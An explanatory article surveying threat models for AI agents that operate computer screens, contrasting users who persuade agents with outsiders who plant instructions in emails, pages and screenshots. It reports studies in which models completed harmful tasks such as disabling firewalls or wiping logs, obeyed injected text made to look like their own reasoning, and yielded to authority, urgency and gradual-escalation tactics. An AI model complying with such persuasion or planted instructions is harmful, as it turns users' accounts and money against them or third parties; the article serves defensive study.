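# User persuasion and injected content as threats to AI agents that operate computer screens

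## How a computer-use agent works and who can write into its input

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by reading the screen, as an image or as structured text, and acting through clicks, typing and commands. OpenAI's Operator, described in the *Operator System Card* (2025), was an early example that worked inside a web browser. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now let developers build such agents on their models, and people use the agents to fill in forms, sort email, test websites and buy things.

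An agent that can buy things can also buy the wrong things or send money to the wrong person, and an attacker may want it to. The attacker could be the person giving the agent its instructions, or an outsider whose words the agent reads while working. Published threat models (statements of who an attacker is, what they control and what they want) treat these as different problems because of how text gets into the agent.

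### The loop

At the centre of the agent is a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text and, in these systems, to images as well. The model never touches the computer. It outputs a request, such as a left click at a certain pixel, and an ordinary program that the developer runs carries the request out on a real or virtual machine. Anthropic, in its developer documentation *Computer use tool*, calls the resulting cycle the "agent loop". It goes like this:

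1. The developer's program sends the model a system prompt, which is the standing text that the deployer supplies, together with the user's message. (Anthropic's interface adds a passage of its own about the tools.)
2. The model reasons about what to do, in text, and requests an action. Anthropic offers it 17 of them, including clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on small print.
3. The program performs the action and sends back the result, usually a new screenshot.
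4. The model takes in the whole exchange so far plus the new screenshot, and requests the next action. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting anything, or when the program reaches its limit on rounds.

Some agents read an accessibility tree instead of a picture of the screen, or read both. The tree is a structured list of the elements on the screen ("button, labelled Pay now") that software keeps mainly for screen readers. Agents also don't have to act one click at a time. OpenAI recommends in its computer-use guide that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts, so that one request can contain many actions, with loops and conditions.

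### Paying an invoice

Suppose a shop owner is logged in to her mailbox and her bank's website, and her agent has access to both. She asks it to pay an invoice that her printing firm emailed this week, and nobody involved means any harm.

| Step | New material in front of the model | Who wrote it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt: how to use the tools, when to ask before acting | The company deploying the agent, and the model's maker | Nothing yet |
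| 2 | The request to pay the printing firm's invoice | The shop owner | Takes a screenshot |
| 3 | The inbox: names, subject lines, the opening words of twenty emails | Up to twenty correspondents; the mail company wrote the buttons | Picks out the right email and clicks on it |
| 4 | The email and the attached invoice, with amount and account number | The printing firm | Notes the details, opens the bank's site |
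| 5 | The account page, with menus and recent payments | The bank; people who paid the shop wrote the references on their payments | Opens the payment form |
| 6 | The completed form | The bank wrote the labels; the agent typed the values | Asks the owner to approve the payment |
| 7 | Her approval | The shop owner | Clicks "Pay" |
| 8 | The receipt | The bank | Reports that it has paid the invoice |

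The model's own reasoning piles up alongside all this, and the model reads that too.

In step 6, confirmation, the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. Products differ on when this happens. In Google's version, a separate safety check reviews each proposed action and can require the user's approval. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Four relied at least partly on frequent approval prompts. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

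By the end of the task, the shop owner has written two short messages in the agent's input, and strangers have written most of the rest. She and the deploying company are among the agent's principals, the parties whose instructions it is meant to follow. Anthropic also counts itself among the principals of its model Claude. The printing firm and the other nineteen correspondents are not principals. A text's provenance is where it came from, which determines whether it has the authority to instruct the agent.

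The agent cannot do its job if it ignores everything that non-principals write, because the printing firm's email determines how much money moves and to which account. The agent needs to use the facts in the email without following instructions in it.

### One stream of tokens

Everything in the table's second column reaches the model as a single sequence, which fills what engineers call the context window. The sequence consists of tokens, small units of text (a word or a piece of one) or of image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field, write the agent as a policy

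π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c),

meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action a at step t, given the agent's internal state h, what it currently observes o, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. On paper, the goal and the observation are separate arguments. In the running system they are two stretches of the same sequence, and the model computes its next action from all of it together.

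The model processes its input using attention, in which each token draws on other tokens in the sequence, with weights that depend on what the model learned in training. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), every token goes through this same mechanism, and nothing built in marks it as "instruction" or "data", so a token from an attacker's text can influence the model as much as one from the user.

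A computer can mark a region of memory as non-executable, which prevents the processor from running anything stored there. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that language models have no equivalent protection. In a standard model, each token enters as a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding, and the word "transfer" has the same embedding in the shop owner's request as in a stranger's email. The model has to infer from context whether the word belongs to an instruction or to a document.

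Michael and Roesner hold that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". That fairly describes current products, but "unavoidably" may be too strong for future designs. Zverev and colleagues built a model that conflates them less. They left the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotated those of data tokens. To rotate an embedding, which is a list of numbers, they split it into pairs and turned each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The rotation destroys no information, and it lets the model tell from its first layer which tokens are data.

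They then fine-tuned several models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters this way, and compared them with the same models using ordinary markers and a prompt explaining which part was which. On one test of planted instructions, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder test it fell only from 45% to 36%. So the rotation helps, but it is far less reliable than non-executable memory. The tests also used single text exchanges, whereas a computer-use agent may process an hour of screenshots.

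### Roles, and what training does with them

Deployed agents mostly rely on role labels. The developer's program tags each piece of input as system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool (the result of an action). Training teaches the model to rank these roles in what is called an instruction hierarchy.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks fixed rules that nobody can override first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, the developer's instructions, and then the user's. Tool outputs, quoted text and images have no authority by default, so an agent should treat instructions that appear in a screenshot as information rather than as commands.

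The words "by default" matter because users often delegate authority. A user may tell the agent to follow the security instructions on the company wiki, and the page then carries authority unless someone has tampered with it. OpenAI discusses this case and wants the agent to stop and ask if the page tells it to switch off two-factor authentication. Delegation can also be implicit. A programmer who asks for a new feature expects the agent to respect the project's README file without being told to. OpenAI therefore asks the model to use judgement. It should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. This seems sensible, but the model that the attacker is trying to fool still decides which instructions to follow.

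The labels can also be coarse. In Anthropic's interface, the screenshot is sent to the model in a message with the role "user", the same role used for the shop owner's request. Only a marker on the block inside that message identifies the screenshot as a tool result.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how much attention models pay to role tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with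 all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. The style of the passages was therefore enough to produce the internal activity that the classifier associated with reasoning tags, and the actual tags made little difference.

Confusion about roles seems to affect whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. They conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model.

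In another of their experiments, plain planted commands worked only 0–2% of the time on all but one of the models. They attribute this to the models having memorised what common attacks look like. When they added text imitating the model's own reasoning to the same planted command, success rose to between 56% and 70%. This fits their explanation well but doesn't rule out that the models perceive roles weakly and unreliably. Either explanation is consistent with *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which treats role labels as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary.

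### What a screen adds

A chatbot with no tools has the same mixed input, since somebody can paste a hostile document into it, but the worst it can do is produce bad text. A model that controls a mouse can also take actions on the computer.

In step 3 of the invoice task, a single screenshot can contain text from up to twenty correspondents alongside the mail company's buttons. When the input is text, a developer can put the untrusted part in quotation marks or a tagged block, as OpenAI advises. This is hard to do for one line of an inbox in a screenshot, so one label has to cover the whole image. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on webpages or inside images may override the user's, and it runs classifiers on screenshots to detect such instructions. A web page's author can also write labels in the accessibility tree that a person looking at the page never sees.

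The agent also acts through the user's accounts. Because the shop owner has logged in, the bank treats the agent's click as hers. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises as a result. For example, a click is a very small action, but on certain buttons it exercises the owner's full authority over her money. Anthropic accordingly cautions that using an agent in applications that require a login raises the risk of a bad outcome from planted instructions.

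Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, leaking a password or, in some cases, transferring money. Opening a web address can give away data if the address contains it, and OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. Speed adds to the risk. Anthropic's model can request a click, some typing and another click in one batch. Because a batch can finish a multistep operation in a single turn, Anthropic tells developers to place any human check before each action.

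### Terms for attacks and their results

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get a model past its safety rules. User-side persuasion is a jailbreak in which the user relies only on their own messages to try to get an agent to do something harmful. Prompt injection is an attack in which the model treats text with little or no authority as an instruction from someone with more. When an outsider plants that text in a page, message or file, the attack is usually called indirect prompt injection, or injected content for short. The terms sometimes overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a higher-ranking role, and other researchers use "direct" prompt injection for attacks that arrive through the chat.

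Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, and interpreting it requires knowing what was counted. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each, the rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. The rate also depends on how success is defined. In the planted-command experiment above, success meant that the agent had uploaded a private file to a remote server. The choice of attacks matters at least as much. TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks that an automated attacker generated, and on an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks. These figures come from different tests with different attacks, so they don't show that indirect attacks are 75 times more effective.

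An agent refuses when it declines to do what it was asked. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and because agents can do this, a low attack success rate can't be the only goal. An agent that refused to pay any invoice would never pay a fraudulent one, but the shop owner would stop using it.

The first attacker is a user in the shop owner's position, who has real authority to instruct the agent and uses it to persuade the agent to do harm. The second is an outsider who has no authority over the agent and can only put text where the agent will read it.

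## How threat models for these agents are framed

A threat model usually covers who the attacker is, what they control, what they want, what they know about the system and where they stand in relation to it. For computer-use agents, it also helps to ask whether the attacker sees the agent's replies, how many tries they get, and what the agent should do when it encounters the attack.

A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) names some of the usual assumptions about what attackers can do and know. It calls the ability to send a model messages "query access", and the ability to alter documents or pages that a model will later read "resource control". A user has query access. An outsider who plants content has resource control and doesn't need access to the application. NIST also distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole system, including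 the numbers that training produced, from black-box attackers, who know very little about its insides. The user and the outsider are both probably close to black-box, but they lack different information about the system.

| | User who persuades | Outsider who plants content |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A principal with real but limited authority | No authority over the agent |
| Controls | Their own messages, and the order they come in | Part of what the agent reads: a page, an email, a file, a tool's output |
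| Knows | The task, the accounts involved and everything the agent has replied | The planted text; usually not the user's request or the rest of the screen |
| Sees the agent's replies | Yes, after every message | Usually not, though an effect such as a payment may be visible |
| Number of tries | As many as the deployer tolerates, each shaped by the last reply | Often one per victim, but with many possible victims |
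| Who suffers the harm | Usually other people, sometimes the deployer or the user | Usually the user, sometimes people the agent contacts for the user |
| What the agent should do | Refuse the harmful act, however the user rewords it | Ignore the planted instruction, finish the user's task if that is safe, and warn the user if necessary |

The biggest practical difference between a user and an outsider is feedback. A user whose harmful request is refused can often learn from the refusal what the agent objected to, then drop that detail, supply a reason for it or split the request into parts. An outsider who sends an email that an agent reads days later may never learn what happened, and can't know in advance what the owner will have asked the agent to do by then. Text that seems plausible when the agent is paying invoices may make no sense when it is booking a train.

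The outsider can, however, reach many agents. An email that works on one agent in a hundred is a poor attack on one particular shop owner, but it could be very profitable if the outsider sends it to ten thousand shops.

An outsider can sometimes test an attack before using it. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent, send themselves a planted message and rewrite it until it works. NIST also notes that some attacks developed on models that anyone can download carry over to closed models. So an outsider can be an adaptive attacker (one who changes the attack after seeing how earlier attempts fared) during preparation, even if they can't revise the final text after sending it.

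When the user is the attacker, a refusal ends that attempt, but it may be what an outside attacker wants. NIST counts planted text that stops a system from serving its legitimate user as an attack on availability. For example, an outsider could easily sabotage an agent that abandons its owner's invoice whenever it sees a suspicious email. The deployer can also ban a malicious user, as NIST suggests, but an outsider may have no account to close.

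### Three parties who might be at fault

Not all published threat models include both attackers, and some include cases with no attacker. When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, for example, it sorted the risks by which party might be "misaligned", a word AI researchers usually apply to a model whose aims differ from its makers'. A misaligned user might ask for a harmful task, a misaligned model might make a harmful mistake, or the website might be adversarial.

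OpenAI then matched safeguards to these parties. For harmful tasks, it trained the model to refuse, blocked certain websites and planned to monitor for abuse. For mistakes, it relied mainly on asking the user to confirm actions. It also had Operator decline some high-stakes jobs, including banking transactions, so the January 2025 version would have turned down the shop owner's invoice. For adversarial websites, it trained the model to resist planted instructions and added a separate monitor to catch them.

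A list of attackers would leave out the model's own mistakes, which can also harm users. OpenAI ran the agent, without safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling ordinary use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date, which could lead the user to miss a dose.

The three categories overlap. Later in the same document, OpenAI describes prompt injection as the final category of model mistakes, rather than as the fault of a website. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the website supplies the hostile text and the model errs by obeying it. But they would lead to different counts, because a hostile page that the agent ignores would still count as a hostile page but not as a model mistake.

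### Risks from the user and risks from the environment

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divides its 492 virtual-machine tasks by the origin of the risk into 254 environmental and 238 user-originated tasks. It does not treat the model as a separate source of risk.

The environmental tasks come in six kinds: phishing websites (56), phishing emails (32), pop-ups and advertisements (50), reCAPTCHA checks (33), account fraud (33) and "induced text" (50). Most of these involve someone trying to deceive the agent, but the reCAPTCHA tasks don't. A reCAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Yang and colleagues count it as a risk that the agent solves one without a human's authorisation and so defeats the website's protection.

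The user-originated tasks are grouped by the kind of software or activity involved (web, social media, office, files, operating system, code and multimedia), not by what the user intended. Some users ask the agent to post misinformation or to help with something illegal. Others are only careless, such as a user who tells the agent to upload code to a public repository without noticing that it contains private keys. An agent should refuse to help spread misinformation, but it should warn the careless user, who would probably be grateful. A single rate for "user-originated risk" combines these two kinds of request.

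The benchmark also has no user who argues back. Yang and colleagues label all seven user categories static, and each task comes with a written instruction. In five of the six environmental categories, by contrast, the threat can appear partway through the task. This design works well for measuring what an agent does with a risky request, but it can't measure user-side persuasion, where the attack consists largely of what the user says after the first refusal.

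Yang and colleagues record separately whether the agent intended the risky act, which a language model judges from its reasoning and actions, and whether it completed the act, which fixed rules check. This separation works well for either attacker. An agent that tries to send the money but misses the button counts as unsafe on intention and safe on completion, so completion alone would not distinguish it from an agent that never tried.

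### The outsider's aim as a formula

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) distinguished careless users from malicious ones. They tested agents that write and run code to control a robot arm. Those agents also read email, files and web pages, so the threat models also apply to agents that operate computer screens.

They define three. In T1, a user with a legitimate goal doesn't realise that the instruction is dangerous in the current surroundings, as when someone asks the robot to wipe a power strip and the cloth is wet. The agent should spot the risk on the user's behalf. In T2, the user intends the harm and the agent should refuse. In T3, both the user and the instruction are harmless, and an adversary who can't talk to the agent controls part of what it reads. Sun and Zhang write this adversary's aim as

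max_δ Pr[ g_adv(τ) = 1 | I, s₀, c_benign ⊕ δ ].

The symbols mean the following:

- I is the user's instruction.
- s₀ is the state of the environment at the start. For the robot this is the scene around the arm. For a screen agent it would be the open windows and logged-in accounts.
- c_benign is the ordinary text that the agent's tools return, such as emails, files and web pages.
- δ (delta) is the text that the adversary plants, and ⊕ marks its combination with the ordinary text.
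- τ (tau) is the trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end.
- g_adv is a test of the trajectory that gives 1 if the adversary got what they wanted.
- Pr is a probability, which the formula needs because an agent can behave differently on identical input. The vertical bar means "given".

An adversary who plants text controls only that text, δ, and chooses it to make their preferred outcome most likely, given the user's instruction I, the starting state and everything else the agent reads. A malicious user chooses I instead, and in a conversation chooses it again after every reply.

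The formula holds I and s₀ fixed, so it describes the best text against one particular request in one particular setting. An outsider who doesn't know the request has a harder problem. They would have to choose δ to maximise the average of that probability over all the requests and settings in which an agent might come across the text:

max_δ E_(I, s₀) Pr[ g_adv(τ) = 1 | I, s₀, c_benign ⊕ δ ],

where E stands for the average. The second formula is an adaptation and does not appear in Sun and Zhang's paper. Their test cases are closer to the first. They wrote each instruction, its planted text and its delivery channel by hand, and the agent could not complete any of the T3 tasks without reading the planted text.

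Testing an agent on planted text it has already read is a sensible way to find out whether it can resist. But the result is the attack's chance of success once the agent has read the text, which is higher than the chance that a planted email succeeds in real use. If agents opened such an email in one task out of ten, and the attack worked in 80% of those tasks, the attacker would succeed in 8% of all tasks.

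Sun and Zhang's scoring shows how the threat model affects what a study counts. They label each run as a successful attack, a case where the agent recognised the risk and declined or consulted the user, or a case where the agent missed the risk but didn't manage to do the harm. None of these labels describes an agent that ignores a planted instruction and completes the user's task, which is the best outcome under T3. Their percentages also imply that 17 of the 36 cases belong to T1, 8 to T2 and 11 to T3, so in almost half the cases behind the overall "attack success rate", nobody is attacking.

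### Surveys that mostly trust the user

Several broader accounts of agent security treat an outsider as the standard attacker. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) assume a remote adversary who can shape web content, linked files, interface layouts and tool outputs, but can't alter the model or the platform. The agent works in a session that is already logged in, which they call a trusted user session. They also assume that existing defences, including confirmation, are rules of thumb that a misled model can get around.

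Jones and colleagues, who tested mainly Operator, sort the dangers into seven classes:

- deceptive interfaces
- remote code execution, in which the attacker gets the computer to run a program of their choosing
- exposure of the agent's reasoning
- bypassing of human approval
- indirect prompt injection
- confusion between the agent's identity and the user's
- harmful content and unwanted inferences about people

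This is a useful checklist for someone testing an agent, but its classes can overlap. Indirect prompt injection is an entry point, remote code execution is a result, and bypassing approval is the failure of a safeguard. One of the paper's case studies uses injection to achieve code execution, so it belongs to at least two classes. Counting incidents by class would count some of them more than once.

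Chen and colleagues start from three trust boundaries, places where something trusted meets something less trusted. The first is between what the user wrote and what the agent encounters while running, with the user's intent on the trusted side. The second is between trusted means of acting and external tools, and the third is between memory for one task and memory that lasts beyond it. Their baseline attacker controls some combination of screen content, retrieved content and tool output.

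Chen and colleagues illustrate the framework with an agent that is asked to download one invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner contains an instruction to export much more, the agent has overly broad permission to upload files, and nothing requires approval. If the agent adopts the banner's instruction as its plan, they call the failure objective corruption. If the agent keeps its original goal but the loose permission allows an unsafe export, they call it environmental misbinding. If the agent exports extra files because it read its task too broadly, without clear steering by an attacker, they call it scope overreach.

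The three diagnoses suggest different repairs, as intended. But to choose between them, an investigator has to work out what the agent's goal was at the time, and the only evidence may be a log of clicks and the agent's own account of its reasoning. Chen and colleagues present the scheme as a heuristic, which seems right.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, does make room for a malicious user. Chu describes attackers along four dimensions:

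- Position: an external party, a "semi-trusted principal" such as a malicious user, or someone in the supply chain who can tamper with models or tools before the agent uses them.
- Knowledge: black-box, gray-box or white-box.
- Goal: to extract private data, to alter the agent's behaviour or to disrupt its operation.
- Persistence: a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions.

The shop owner's two attackers clearly differ in position but may be identical in every other way. It also helps to include persistence in the threat model, because planted text that enters an agent's long-term memory can do damage weeks later, in a session where nobody has planted anything.

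Chu leaves human misuse of AI, such as writing malware or automating phishing, to a separate literature, so the malicious user appears mainly as someone attacking the system and not as someone using it to hurt other people. Chu's list of attacker goals accordingly has only the three traditional aims of computer security. NIST adds a fourth for generative AI, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner placed on its use. A user who talks an agent into defrauding a stranger fits this fourth aim much better than the other three.

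Chu's main proposal is to sort threats by the part of the agent they exploit, using seven layers from the underlying model up to governance. Chu argues that a designer can learn what an attack is from a label such as "prompt injection" or "jailbreaking", but not where to put the defence. Chu also offers a proof that a control confined to one layer can't detect an attack confined to another, though this follows almost directly from the assumption that the layers share nothing that a control could read. The proof also can't show whether a safeguard against users works against outsiders, because Chu places direct injection by the user and indirect injection through a web page in the same layer, the one that executes tools.

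### What the words mean

The vocabulary reflects these differences, since direct and indirect prompt injection usually have different attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (March 2025 edition), uses "direct prompting attack" as the broad term for attacks by the primary user. These include jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, in which the user adds instructions to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, NIST observes, the primary user is often the one harmed.

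OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, separates user persuasion from injected content less sharply. According to its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the vulnerability occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways". The definition mentions only user prompts, though OWASP also applies the term to planted content. It also leaves unclear whose intentions count. Planted content makes the agent act against the user's intentions, whereas a persuasive user gets the behavior they intended, against the developer's intentions.

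SC Media reported that OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and had distinguished direct from indirect techniques more clearly by 2025. The third edition of OWASP's list, published on 4 August 2026, again ranked prompt injection first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti, a security company, quotes the new edition as locating the danger wherever a model reads untrusted input. The entry is too broad to show whether security practitioners worry more about their users or about third parties.

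The first entry in OWASP's separate 2026 list for agents is "Agent Goal Hijack". The security company Aikido summarises this as an attacker altering an agent's objectives through malicious text. Its examples include poisoned emails, PDFs and meeting invitations. The word "hijack" fits attacks by outsiders better than attacks by users, because a malicious user can set the agent's goal directly.

"Misuse" can also mean either a plain harmful request that the agent carries out immediately or one that it refuses at first and carries out only after persuasion. Sun and Zhang's malicious users make their requests openly, and RiOSWorld's written instructions likewise test the initial request. NIST's misuse enablement requires the attacker to circumvent a restriction, which suggests persuasion or some other technique. A 60% misuse success rate could therefore mean that the agent has no working safeguards,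 or that it has good ones that fail under pressure. A study of persuasion needs to report how often the plain request succeeds so that readers can tell what the persuasion added.

Definitions also differ on whether injected content has to contain an instruction. OpenAI's definition requires one. In one of Sun and Zhang's injection examples, an email falsely gives the maximum rotation of a robot's joint as 40 degrees, when the configured limit is 320. The agent changes the setting to match, and the arm loses most of its reach. The email could work just by stating the false limit, without a command. Similarly, the shop owner could receive a forged invoice with the fraudster's account number, and an agent trained to ignore every instruction in an email might still pay it. A definition based on what the outsider wants to change covers attacks with or without instructions.

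### Sorting by attacker, by channel or by harm

Organising a threat model by attacker helps clarify what the agent should do and who needs protecting. For example, the agent should refuse to make a payment if the owner is trying to launder money, but should ignore an instruction to make the same payment to the same account if a stranger planted it. However, this kind of model has no natural place for events without an attacker, such as OpenAI's misdated reminder or harm that follows from an innocent instruction. The agent also can't observe who the attacker is and can only infer it from text and some labels.

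Sorting threats by entry channel is practical because the developer's program can detect whether input arrived in the chat, in a screenshot or from a tool. This makes a channel a good place to attach a filter. But the channel doesn't always show who wrote the input. If the user pastes a fraudster's email into the chat, the fraudster's words arrive through the user's channel. A malicious user can also put a request in a file and ask the agent to follow it. A single screenshot of an inbox can contain text from many senders.

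Sorting threats by harm is the natural choice for someone deciding how much to spend on protection or which actions need confirmation, because a £2,000 loss is the same size whoever caused it. Sun and Zhang group harms into physical injury and hazards, damage and waste, compromise of the computer, and prohibited content, and find that the first two occur under several of their threat models. This overlap limits the method, because a designer who knows only that the agent might send money to the wrong account can't tell whether to improve its refusals, its handling of email or its ability to copy an account number.

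These schemes can be combined. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) classifies 284 distinct attacks on AI agents, drawn from 98 sources, by their main causal mechanism. It records the attacker's access, the delivery channel, the objective and the impact separately. The same kind of planted instruction can therefore count as one mechanism whether it appears in a web page or an email. Two attacks delivered in the same file count separately if one depends on the model obeying text and the other on the computer running code. The top-ranked class depended on the unit counted, since attacks involving tools and the agent's actions formed the largest class by number of attacks, but prompt injection appeared in the most papers.

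The best available approach is to record the attacker's identity, the channel and the harm separately, which adds a few columns to a researcher's spreadsheet. The attacker's identity has to come first when comparing user persuasion with injected content, because without it a researcher cannot tell whether the agent behaved correctly. The channel and the harm still need their own entries. If users ask for fraud by chat while outsiders plant requests for harmless pop-ups by email, the test varies all three at once, and a difference in success rates could come from any of them.

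## How a user persuades an agent to do harm

A user who wants an agent to do something harmful can simply ask, and needs persuasion only if the agent refuses. The baseline for judging what persuasion adds is therefore how often agents comply with plain harmful requests.

### Plain harmful requests

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a test built around 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall, adding a hidden administrator account or wiping a system's logs. The agent controlled a Linux computer with no connection to real networks, and it had the computer's password. The user gave one instruction, and the agent had up to 15 steps to carry it out. A program then inspected the computer, checking for example whether the firewall was off, so the result didn't depend on what the agent claimed to have done.

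Tian and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. They ran each model both as an agent that types commands and as one that sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed by typing commands | Harmful tasks completed through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 80.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 17.3% |
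| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.9% | 17.3% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro refused none of the tasks when it could type commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 36.5% of them and still completed about half.

The lower rates for screen use are only partly due to refusals. Some agents did refuse more often when working through the screen (Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals rose to 61.5%), but many failures came from clumsiness. For example, an agent told to disable the firewall might open a web browser or an office program and get stuck there. UI-TARS-1.5, a system designed for operating screens, completed 42.3% of the tasks and refused only 3.9%. Clumsiness is a poor safeguard because developers are working hard to remove it.

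To tell whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unwilling or unable to do the harmful tasks it didn't complete, Tian and colleagues gave it harmless tasks of similar structure and difficulty. It refused none of these and completed 82.7%, compared with 59.6% of the harmful tasks. Its safety training therefore seems to have stopped only a little over a quarter of the harmful tasks it could do.

Another 52 prompts asked for things that chatbots usually refuse to provide, such as fake news or instructions for making cocaine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with 7.7% of these as a chatbot but 23.1% as an agent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 15.4% to 34.6%. The two settings used the same prompts and differed only in the system prompt, which told the agent that it could use a command line and the internet. So a user could get more harmful help from these models by setting them up as agents, without having to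 persuade them.

These figures need some caution because each model attempted each task only once. A single task changes a score by 1.9 points, and the apparent decline in safety from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 at the command line amounts to four tasks. Some of the requests could also be harmless, since a person who asks an agent to find the login keys on a computer or recover the password of a zip file may own the computer or the file. The models are also old, and on another benchmark, DTap, plain harmful requests almost never succeeded.

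Tian and colleagues also had a second model monitor the agents and flag malicious tasks, with an average accuracy of 72%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored agents running on the same model, it caught 75.0% of the malicious tasks if it could read the instruction and the agent's reasoning, but 63.9% if it saw only the actions. Copying someone's pictures into another folder looks the same whether the purpose is backup or theft, so the monitor often had to rely on words that a user can choose.

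### Making the request look acceptable

Suppose an employee at the shop asks the shop's agent to send the customers' details to his private email address, and the agent refuses. He now has several ways to make the same act look acceptable.

To persuade an agent to leak a customer list, a user could claim authority by telling it that the owner has put him in charge of customer records. He could claim urgency to give the agent a reason to skip its usual checks. He could use a procedural pretext, such as describing the transfer as a routine step in a backup. Or he could escalate gradually, asking the agent to open the list, then sort it, then save a copy, and finally attach the copy to an email. The first three requests are harmless on their own.

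These tactics are hard to defend against because honest users say the same things. Owners do put employees in charge of records, and some jobs really are urgent. An agent that disbelieved every such claim would catch the dishonest employee but be nearly useless to his honest colleagues. An outsider can also use the same tactics in text on a web page.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, brought a systematic list of such tactics into AI safety. They drew on research into how people persuade each other and sorted 40 techniques into 13 strategies. The list includes endorsement by an authority, time pressure, misrepresentation, and the "foot in the door", where the persuader gets agreement to something small before asking for something bigger. Earlier jailbreak research had concentrated on nonsense strings found by optimisation, rare languages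 and ciphers, or fictional scenarios.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful questions using any technique on the list, then sent the rewritten versions to an ordinary copy of GPT-3.5. The ordinary copy blocked all 42 questions when they were asked plainly. Appeals to logic and to authority were among the most effective rewrites, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harm, while threats generally did worse. But no technique worked best for every kind of harm, so a filter that caught only a few techniques wouldn't have solved the problem.

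In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 techniques up to ten times on each of 50 harmful questions, starting a new conversation for each attempt. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave harmful answers to at least 92% of the questions. A question counted as a success if any one of up to 400 attempts worked, so an attacker can reach a high success rate even if most attempts fail. In a shorter comparison with three rounds of attempts, the success rate on Claude 1 and Claude 2 was 0%.

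All of these attacks were single messages to chatbots, so even the foot-in-the-door technique had to fit into one message. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which 48 students tried to get a small Italian-English chat model to misbehave, using an average of about three adversarial messages per conversation. They sorted the persuasion techniques most relevant to jailbreaks into six groups, including authority, urgency, emotional appeals, coercion and repetition. They put falsely claiming administrator status and splitting a task into fragments under other headings, but both count as user persuasion here because the user needs only their own messages.

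Giarrusso and colleagues also explain why gradual attacks are hard to detect. The user spreads the harmful intent over several harmless-looking messages, and it may become explicit only near the end. A filter that checks each message separately could pass the employee's first three requests and have grounds to block only the last.

### A test with phone screens

*Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines persuasion by users of agents that read phone screens. Its test, AXIS, varies how openly the user states the harmful aim (intent salience) and whether the request comes alone or in an escalation chain, a series of messages that moves towards the aim step by step.

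The attacker controls only their own messages. They can't change the screen, plant content in an app or read the system prompt. The attacker may be the device's owner, but An and colleagues also consider a stranger at a shared kiosk or a con artist operating an agent on a victim's screen. The test is about protecting other people's data on the screen, the device itself, and confirmations that matter for safety.

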